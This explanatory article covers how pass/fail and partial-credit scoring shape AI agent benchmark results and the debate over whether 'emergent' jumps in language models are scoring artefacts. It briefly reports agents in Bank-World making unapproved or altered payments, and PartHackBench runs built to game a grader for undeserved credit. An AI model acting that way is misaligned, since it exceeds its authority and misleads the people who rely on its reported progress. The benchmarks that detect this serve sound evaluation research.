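# Binary Task Completion versus Partial-Progress Scoring in AI Agent Benchmarks

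## How agent tasks are scored, and how pass/fail scores can create a jump

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a control program that lets it act over many steps. It can read a file, run a command and choose its next action based on the result. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure for each. Most agent benchmarks mark each attempt as passed or failed and report the share that pass. Some also give credit for the parts of a task that the agent got right.

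The choice of scoring method matters most for long tasks. An agent can get steadily better at the individual steps while still finishing almost no tasks. A chart of finished tasks then stays near zero before rising sharply, and a reader may conclude that agents suddenly acquired a new ability. Researchers have likewise disputed whether the "discontinuous leaps in performance" that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys reflect new abilities or the way performance was scored.

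*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work from the XLANG Lab, includes a long task in which the agent files an expense claim for a conference and a talk. The agent must read the reimbursement policy for the right account codes, find the receipts in an inbox, check the amounts against bank records and look up the employee number in an old claim. Then it has to fill in the form, attach the evidence and submit the claim. The task includes small traps, such as a receipt that lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, which is the figure the agent has to pick out.

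A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In one run at the expense claim, the agent took 493 steps and submitted the claim, but the location for the daily allowance had minor errors and a few images were missing from the attachments. Whether that run counts as a success depends on the scoring rule.

### Binary scores and partial scores

Binary scoring gives a run a score of 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so the expense run scores 0, the same as a run that never opened the inbox. The completion rate is the share of runs that score 1.

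For a partial score, the designers of a benchmark divide the task into checkpoints, intermediate results that the grader tests separately, and give each a weight. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use the standard formula:

partial score = (sum of weight × checkpoint result) ÷ (sum of weights)

Each checkpoint result and the overall score lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple expense claim has four checkpoints: the right receipts, the right amounts, the attachments and the submission, with double weight on the submission. A run that gets everything except the attachments scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The real expense run earned 0.76. Some checkpoints are pass/fail, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others allow partial credit, such as reproducing a measurement, where the agent loses credit as its error grows.

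Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. Its example is a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is a better result than failing at once. Benchmarks can also combine partial credit with pass/fail scoring. Li and colleagues count a task as solved once its partial score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.95. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, gives partial credit but sets the whole score to zero if a run breaks a mandatory requirement. In 41 runs, agents made payments without approval or for a different amount than was approved, and all 41 scored zero regardless of how much of the other work they had done. That seems right for an unauthorised payment, and it shows that partial credit for every completed step is not always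 more informative.

Partial credit for a task can be calculated in several reasonable ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on collecting and presenting information, reports three partial scores alongside the completion rate. For example, a task might have two checkpoints, one with two checks and the other with eight, and a run might pass both checks in the first and six in the second. That run would score 50% by the share of checkpoints fully completed, 87.5% by the average fraction of checks passed per checkpoint, and 80% by the share of all ten checks passed.

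Scores also depend on when progress is checked. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) contains pairs of runs that ended with identical progress, one honest and one designed to collect undeserved credit. A grader that credited any milestone the agent had ever reached scored the dishonest runs 0.252 higher on average, and it caught none of the 14 cases in which the agent had undone its own work. OSWorld 2.0 avoids this error by testing the final state of the computer against all the checkpoints, in any order.

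Completion rates and partial scores can also rank agents differently. On the single-turn tasks in Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus fully completed more runs (42.0% against 38.5%). Opus tended to either complete a run or score nothing, with only 4 runs ending in partial credit, compared with 28 for Gemini. With 25 tasks, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these figures are more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a ranking of the two models.

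Which score is better depends on its purpose. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates a deployment question, whether the whole system succeeds under realistic conditions, from a diagnostic question, why it fails. The deployment question matters to the person waiting for the money, because a claim that the finance office sends back is of little use to them, even if it scored 0.76. A researcher who wants to know whether agents are getting closer to a finished claim needs a finer-grained score.

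### Twenty steps in a row

The simplest model of a long task has n steps, all of them necessary. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the agent gets one step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step and that success at one step has no effect on the next. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then p × p, and the completion rate, the chance of getting all n right, is pⁿ.

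For a task of 20 steps the model gives these figures:

| Step accuracy | Expected errors over 20 steps | Completion rate | Expected share of steps done, if the run stops at its first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% | 90% |

The expected number of errors per run explains the shape. An agent that averages four errors per run will almost never complete a run without one. When the average falls to one, error-free runs become common, and as it falls further they soon become the norm. Raising step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 therefore adds only about a third of a percentage point to the completion rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15 points.

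Longer tasks lower the completion rate in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even at a step accuracy of 0.99, the completion rate falls below one half at 69 steps. At a step accuracy of 0.90, it falls below one half at seven steps. The time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR is based on the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

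The last column of the table comes from a short sum. A run that stops at its first error completes at least one step with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on up to pⁿ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of completed steps, and dividing by n gives the expected share:

p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (n(1 − p))

This partial score starts rising at a much lower p than the completion rate does, but it is not linear in p. Raising step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds about 20 points to the score, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 50. The shape of the curve depends on what happens after an error. A linear score requires a task in which the agent can carry on after an error and the grader tests every step separately. The expected share of steps passed is then p, and the four agents in the table would score 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

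### Compounding, the floor effect and the pass mark

The completion curve in the table steepens even if step accuracy improves at an even pace, because every step has to succeed and the chances of failure compound. More runs will not flatten the curve, since an agent with a step accuracy of 0.90 does finish only 12% of such tasks. The curve therefore does not show how fast the agent improved. Peng and colleagues make the same point about failure. An agent that completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time, so a rate of 41% on the full set is no evidence of a special weakness on long tasks. A rate of 10% would be evidence of one, because the success rates on the separate repairs would not explain it.

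The floor effect is a measurement problem in which an agent improves but its scores stay at or near zero. Suppose a team gives each agent ten runs at the 20-step task. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.80 will fail all ten about 89% of the time. At 0.90, the true completion rate is ten times higher, at 12%, but the agent will still fail all ten about 27% of the time. A chart could easily show scores of 0%, 0% and 40% for agents with step accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

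An agent can fail every run in a small sample and still have a substantial success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automated robot training, gives 95% confidence intervals for ten trials, and with zero successes the true rate could be as high as 28%. In the 20-step model, an agent that gets about 94% of its steps right has a completion rate of 28%, so ten straight failures cannot distinguish it from an agent that never completes the task. When there are no successes, statisticians put an upper limit on the rate with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies this rule to harmful events in tests of agents on networks, where claiming a rate below 1% requires a few hundred runs without a harmful event.

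In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) defined a test's resolution as the smallest difference in success probability that it can detect. To improve resolution, they had language models answer the same question up to 100,000 times, until an answer passed. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and that rate rose steadily with model size. On some tasks, better resolution removed the floor at zero, but the success rate still accelerated more than the usual scaling formula allows.

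However, agents that fail almost every task sometimes make little partial progress either. *GoldiBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional image editing, measures both whether each edit passes and how close it comes to the target. When the agents were given only the goal and had to choose the tools themselves, none of the twelve open models passed more than 2.6% of tasks. Eleven of them had negative average closeness scores, meaning that their edits, on average, moved the image away from the target. The closeness score still ranked the models, but it also showed that most of them were not close to succeeding.

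A faulty task can also produce scores of zero. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the cause is usually a fault in the task. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that none of 19 models ever passed in 18 of 226 groups of runs on multi-part tasks. Reference solutions passed in all 18, but the grader checked intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether these unstated checks or the models' limits caused the failures.

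Pass/fail scoring can hide progress even when there are many runs and pass rates are far from zero, because a nearly finished task gets the same score as an untouched one. On the 20-part tasks in APIFlow-Bench that at least one model passed, 77% of failing runs left the simulated web service in the correct final state and failed only on the answer they returned. Almost all of these runs came from two of the nine simulated environments, so the figure probably describes those tasks more than agents in general.

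Under pass/fail scoring, two runs that both pass get the same score even if one result is much better. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) argues that pass/fail scores become too coarse to separate the leading agents even when the tasks could still separate them, and proposes objectives on which agents can score higher than the reference solution.

Where the pass mark is set can produce a jump in scores on its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991, and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive control program, it scored 95%. The model itself had not changed, but because the control program had, the whole gain can't be attributed to the grading fixes.

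### How sudden the rise looks

The completion rate pⁿ rises steeply but continuously as step accuracy p approaches 1, so intermediate step accuracies give intermediate completion rates. A gap on a chart therefore depends partly on which agents the researchers measured and what they put on the horizontal axis.

Suppose each new generation of a model makes half as many errors per step as the last: 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, then 1.25%. On the 20-step task, the completion rates are about 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. Plotted by generation, these rates form a fairly gentle S-shaped curve. A team that tested only the first and fourth generations would see a leap from 1% to 60%.

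If each generation also needs ten times as much computing power as the one before, the first four generations fall within the first tenth of an ordinary computing-power axis, and the chart shows a near-vertical climb followed by a long plateau. A logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same distance, restores the S-shape. Plotting scores by date can also distort the curve, because companies release models at irregular intervals and a quiet year followed by two releases looks like a burst of progress. The choice of axis can even reverse a comparison between agents. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 generated the most text of any agent but took among the fewest turns.

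A jump in task completion is a scoring artefact if step accuracy rose smoothly and the jump disappears under another reasonable scoring rule. If the finer measurements jump too, the agents' ability probably did change abruptly. A scoring artefact may still matter a great deal in practice, because an agent that goes from finishing 1% of expense claims to finishing 60% has become useful, even if its step accuracy rose smoothly.

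### When steps are not independent

All the figures from the 20-step model assume that the steps are independent. The cases, which range from language-model arithmetic to simulated network attacks, test that assumption. Peng and colleagues treat pⁿ as a null model, a baseline for comparison with real agents. They state that it assumes constant step accuracy, independent failures and no recovery from errors.

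In APIFlow-Bench, Wan and colleagues measured how often each model passed single subtasks, multiplied those rates to predict its pass rate on chains of 20, and compared the prediction with the actual result. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks on average, which implies a pass rate of about 35% on the chains, but it passed 72.7% of them. Across all 19 models, on the chains without the suspect tasks, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

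Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. GPT-5.5's rate is about what six independent steps would give, so the effective number of required steps may have been well below 20. Wan and colleagues also point to correlation between steps, since a model that handles the early parts of a simulated environment tends to handle the later parts, so failures are concentrated in some runs and other runs have none.

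Dependence between steps can also lower the completion rate. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Their early work made later steps harder, so a forecast based on step accuracy from correct code would be too high.

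An agent's chance of completing a task also depends on how much progress it loses after an error. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests for dangerous abilities in which an agent starts from a prepared state at each milestone and fails every time. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If every error sends it back to the beginning, those forty failures are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same failures support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

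Learning to recover from errors could produce an entirely real jump in completion rate. If an agent with a step accuracy of 0.90 learns to notice each error and retry the step once, with the same chance of success, its effective step accuracy rises to 0.99. Its completion rate on the 20-step task then rises from 12% to 82%, although it is no better at any single attempt. In practice, second attempts may succeed less often than first attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a control program for coding, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference may arise because failed edits are more common on harder tasks.

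## Language-model arithmetic: the first dispute over jumps and metrics

The argument over sudden jumps began with language models doing sums. These models write an answer as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. If the grader accepts only a fully correct answer, every token is a required step, so the pⁿ model applies to a sum as it does to an expense claim.

### The jumps that Wei and colleagues reported

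In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One of their examples was the arithmetic test in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

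Ganguli and colleagues had published similar figures for three-digit addition, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* repeats. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, those scores would imply that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Between the first two models, the share of correct sums rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size, and between the last two it rose by about 19. The implied share of correct digits rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13. This calculation is rough, since some answers have four digits and GPT-3's tokens don't always match single digits, but it shows how steady improvement on digits could look like a sudden ability to add.

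Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, writing that exact match, which is binary scoring of an answer's text, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They considered the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps rise above chance, and because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

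Wei and colleagues also tried a finer score, cross-entropy loss, on six BIG-Bench tasks. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, so it falls as that probability rises, even if the model still gets the question wrong. The loss improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still near chance, but they could not use it to predict when the jump would come.

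### Scoring the same sums in two ways

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this caveat into a set of predictions. They started from scaling laws, the observation that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. Let N be the number of parameters, and let c and a be positive constants. They supposed that

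loss per token = (c ÷ N)ᵃ

The probability of a correct token is then exp(−loss). For an answer of L tokens, with independent errors, this gives

exact-match accuracy ≈ exp(−L × loss)

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − exp(−loss))

Suppose the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. The chance of a correct token then rises from 45% to 67% to 82%, and the chance of a correct five-token answer from 2% to 14% to 37%. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives that a model must be k to the power 1/a times as large to reach a given accuracy on items with k parts as on items with one. At the rate in this example, five-token answers would need about 210 times as many parameters as one-token answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent and use the formulas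 as an approximation.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On that score, the models improved smoothly with size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the scoring rule. However, four models are too few to establish the exact shape of either curve, especially with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest.

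Their second prediction, about the floor effect, was that a longer test would reveal some correct answers from the small models. With more sums, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the pⁿ model predicts.

In their survey, Berti and colleagues object to how the paper plots these results. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the curve looks gentle even where accuracy is climbing steeply. The larger tests show that the small models could do a few of the sums, so the ability no longer has an apparent starting point, but Berti and colleagues are right that the later rise is still just as steep.

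### Jumps across BIG-Bench and in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues next asked whether jumps across BIG-Bench depended on the task or the metric. Possible emergence appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

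The count of five metrics depends on a cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues used a threshold of 100 on an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Berti and colleagues consider this threshold too strict and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. But their own example of a jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of only 8.5, so it would fail the looser test too. The 92% figure avoids this problem because it comes from the hand-labelled list. It would be stronger evidence if reported with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, since common metrics will show more jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that many tasks have several metrics and that the jumps do not appear under the others.

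They also suspected that some jumps were due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which gives tens of thousands of combinations where a sharp rise could appear.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of metric alone can create a jump. They produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. Small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. In another experiment, models classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but a jump appeared when success required classifying all three characters in a group correctly. These experiments don't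 show how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

The paper states this limit explicitly and says that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a broader claim in public when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Korean questions with a known answer at every step

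Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same effect in longer reasoning. Their program generates questions with a solution to each step, so a grader can find a model's first mistake. In one question, it is Korea's National Foundation Day in 1993, and someone says their birthday was the day before yesterday. The model has to give the lunar date three days after the birthday. It must know that the holiday falls on 3 October, count back two days, count forward three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. Date questions take five steps and questions about zodiac signs take up to seven. The benchmark has 50 of each.

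Son and colleagues plotted the scores of 19 models against the computing power used to train them. The scores stayed near zero and then rose abruptly, though the best model, OpenAI's o1, still averaged only 45%. For each step, Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of all but the top five models and used it to predict how those five would do. The predictions were accurate at every intermediate step and failed only at the final one. Since the last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, they suggest that the jump came from errors accumulating along the way rather than from a new ability.

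That reading is plausible, but the regression supports it less than it first appears to. If errors accumulated evenly, a straight line should fit slightly worse at each later step instead of failing only at the end. The floor effect could also explain the failure. Where the weaker models score near zero, a line through their results is almost flat and will underpredict any model that gets a reasonable number of answers right, whatever the reason for its success. Another complication is that GPT-4o, one of the models being tested, also graded the answers and located the errors. Son and colleagues hypothesize that dividing the questions into smaller steps would produce straight-line trends throughout.

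### What a nearly correct sum is worth

Token edit distance counts wrong tokens, however far the answer is from the correct value. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* argues for partial credit with the example of 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. The correct answer is 378, so 376 also has one wrong digit but is only 2 too low. If each digit is a token, 376 and 2724 have the same edit distance from their correct answers.

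A smooth edit-distance curve doesn't prove that the ability to add grew smoothly. A model could improve its score by learning how long the answer should be, or by getting the last digit right, which requires no carrying. This objection is much weaker against the explanation of the jump, because exact match requires every token to be correct and edit distance measures progress towards that.

Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* replied to the mirage paper by arguing that exact match measures what people want from arithmetic. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and he thought any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary. He would value a smoother score if it could be used on small models to predict the jump, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also noted that smoother scores sometimes jump, as on a task that involves transliterating from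 the phonetic alphabet, where the cross-entropy loss curve bends sharply.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a related argument in the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). In his example, an athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply once their usual height approaches a metre. Barak accepted that many abrupt jumps in performance disappear under another metric, but denied that this makes every emergent ability a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several correct steps in a row, and one mistake can ruin everything after it, so a score that requires every step to be correct measures the right thing for these tasks.

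Wei and Barak defend a choice of score, and they can both be right even if Schaeffer and colleagues have correctly explained the arithmetic jump. As with the expense claim, the all-or-nothing score suits someone who needs the finished result, while the finer score suits a researcher checking whether the smaller models were improving.

Forecasting is harder. Barak notes that people often don't know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict a future model's average loss but not which new tasks it will complete. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

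### Thresholds on multiple-choice exams

Compounding over tokens can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice question that takes one token to answer. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed these jumps to all-or-nothing grading. On several BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

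Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared the models' test scores with their pre-training loss, the average loss per token on that text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four tests were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

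On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured a continuous score, the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and it began to improve at the same threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues explain that it can improve without a model knowing more of the answers. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. The models in the study beat 0.75 only after passing the threshold. By a similar calculation, Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had seen smooth progress.

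Their results show that a continuous metric doesn't remove every threshold. They found a bend followed by a gradual climb, which is less dramatic than the leap in arithmetic. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so it can't be generalized to other models.

Schaeffer later qualified the claim that continuous metrics make progress predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked five model families through each stage of scoring on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they first measured the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. For about 90% of questions, its correlation with training compute was above 0.75. When they restricted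 the probabilities to the available options, the share of such questions fell to 40%. Using the Brier score did not restore it, and using accuracy reduced it further. This happens because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow, so a forecaster has to predict those as well.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

The GPT-3 experiment had one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to do addition, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models practised on sums of up to 35 digits and then attempted sums of 40 digits. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that succeeded at the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success.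 The share of models scoring above 20% rose much more gradually, apart from an abrupt change when the networks went from two layers to three.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring rule had not created the divide between success and failure. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump if neighbouring models fall into different groups by chance, and a smooth slope if they fall into the same one. Nobody knows whether chance affected the GPT-3 curves, because training hundreds of models of that size would be extremely expensive.

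For a test closer to ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. Some of the sudden progress on such exams may therefore come from learning the format, while knowledge of the subjects improves more gradually.

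Other recent evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. But pooling so many model families could hide jumps that happen at a different size in each family. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models began to learn the facts abruptly at certain model sizes and certain proportions of biographies. These transitions also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them.

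*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that before calling an ability emergent, researchers try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and look for changes inside the model that precede the visible jump. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell give the most weight to the internal evidence, arguing that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent without a mechanism inside the model that explains it. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have not yet applied that test to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

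## Repeating one easy step: a controlled test of how errors add up

Arithmetic answers are only a few tokens long, so they are a weak guide to tasks with hundreds of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a task that repeats one easy step any number of times.

Sinha and colleagues were motivated partly by a dispute about long puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues had argued that models which reason at length before answering still fail once a puzzle gets long enough, and that this showed a limit on their reasoning. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later supported that view on one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between towers. Even though the prompt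 spelled out the algorithm, accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

### From step accuracy to task length

The 20-step model fixes the length of a task and gives the completion rate. Sinha and colleagues fixed the completion rate, s, and solved for the length, H. They kept that model's assumptions, including that any error fails the task, which gives

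pᴴ = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

The paper calls H the horizon and rounds it up to a whole step. With s = 0.5, the horizon is 693 steps at a step accuracy p of 0.999, 69 at 0.99, and 7 at 0.90. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

Suppose each generation of a model completes tasks twice as long as the last, half the time:

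| Steps completed half the time | Step accuracy required | Gain in step accuracy | Completion rate on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.71% | – | 0.1% |
| 4 | 84.09% | 13.4 points | 3% |
| 8 | 91.70% | 7.6 points | 18% |
| 16 | 95.76% | 4.1 points | 42% |
| 32 | 97.86% | 2.1 points | 65% |
| 64 | 98.92% | 1.1 points | 81% |

On a benchmark of single steps, progress would seem to slow from 13 points a generation to one, while on a pass/fail benchmark of 20-step tasks the same models would climb from almost nothing to 81%. Sinha and colleagues connect the first column to METR's finding that the length of software tasks models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, doubled about every seven months.

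The formula only converts one measure into another. The doubling will continue only if developers can keep halving the error rate, and later halvings may be much harder than earlier ones.

### Keeping a running total

Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the experimenters sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If *alarm* is 88, *coach* is −31 and *doubt* is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. One step is one look-up and one addition. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to execute the plan.

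Sinha and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistakes through that turn, which is the completion rate for a task that ends there. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A mistake in turn 3 therefore lowers task accuracy for that turn and every later one, but lowers turn accuracy only for turn 3.

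The test used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three of Google's Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each model ran 100 times, with instructions to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

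A constant step accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. All hundred first steps were correct, so by the rule of three the true first-step accuracy was probably at least 97%, and a constant 97% would give a horizon of 23 turns. The turn-by-turn scores show directly that turn accuracy fell steadily as the runs went on.

A test of the first step alone would have scored both the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models at 100%, hiding the difference that the stricter score showed on a longer task. This is a ceiling effect, the reverse of the floor effect, and it shows that a step-by-step score is not always more sensitive.

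To locate the difficulty, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the step separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. Roughly a tenth of replies broke the format rules. Qwen3-8B broke them more often, mainly by writing out the sum where only the total was allowed. The researchers counted these replies as errors but concluded that they were not the main cause of the decline. They are still not negligible, because an error rate below 5% per step is enough to fail half the runs by turn 15.

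### Earlier errors and long contexts

Turn accuracy could fall for two reasons. The context, the text that a model reads before each reply, grows with every turn, and models tend to do worse with long contexts. The context also accumulates the model's own mistakes, and a model trained to predict likely text may follow a record full of errors with another error. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

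They separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's replies before turn 100 with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, which varied the error rate while keeping the length the same. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, so scale had largely removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns. These models still got worse as the errors increased.

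Self-conditioning does not lower task accuracy when a single error fails the run, because the model in a run that still counts has seen no mistakes of its own. Task accuracy can therefore fall below pⁿ only if accuracy per turn declines even on an error-free history. Earlier errors do lower turn accuracy and any partial score that credits steps after the first mistake. They also make it harder for an agent to recover in tasks that allow recovery.

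*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same two effects in long written answers. Changing the share of earlier text that was correct changed the accuracy of what followed, and a longer answer lowered accuracy even when that share stayed fixed.

### What thinking changed

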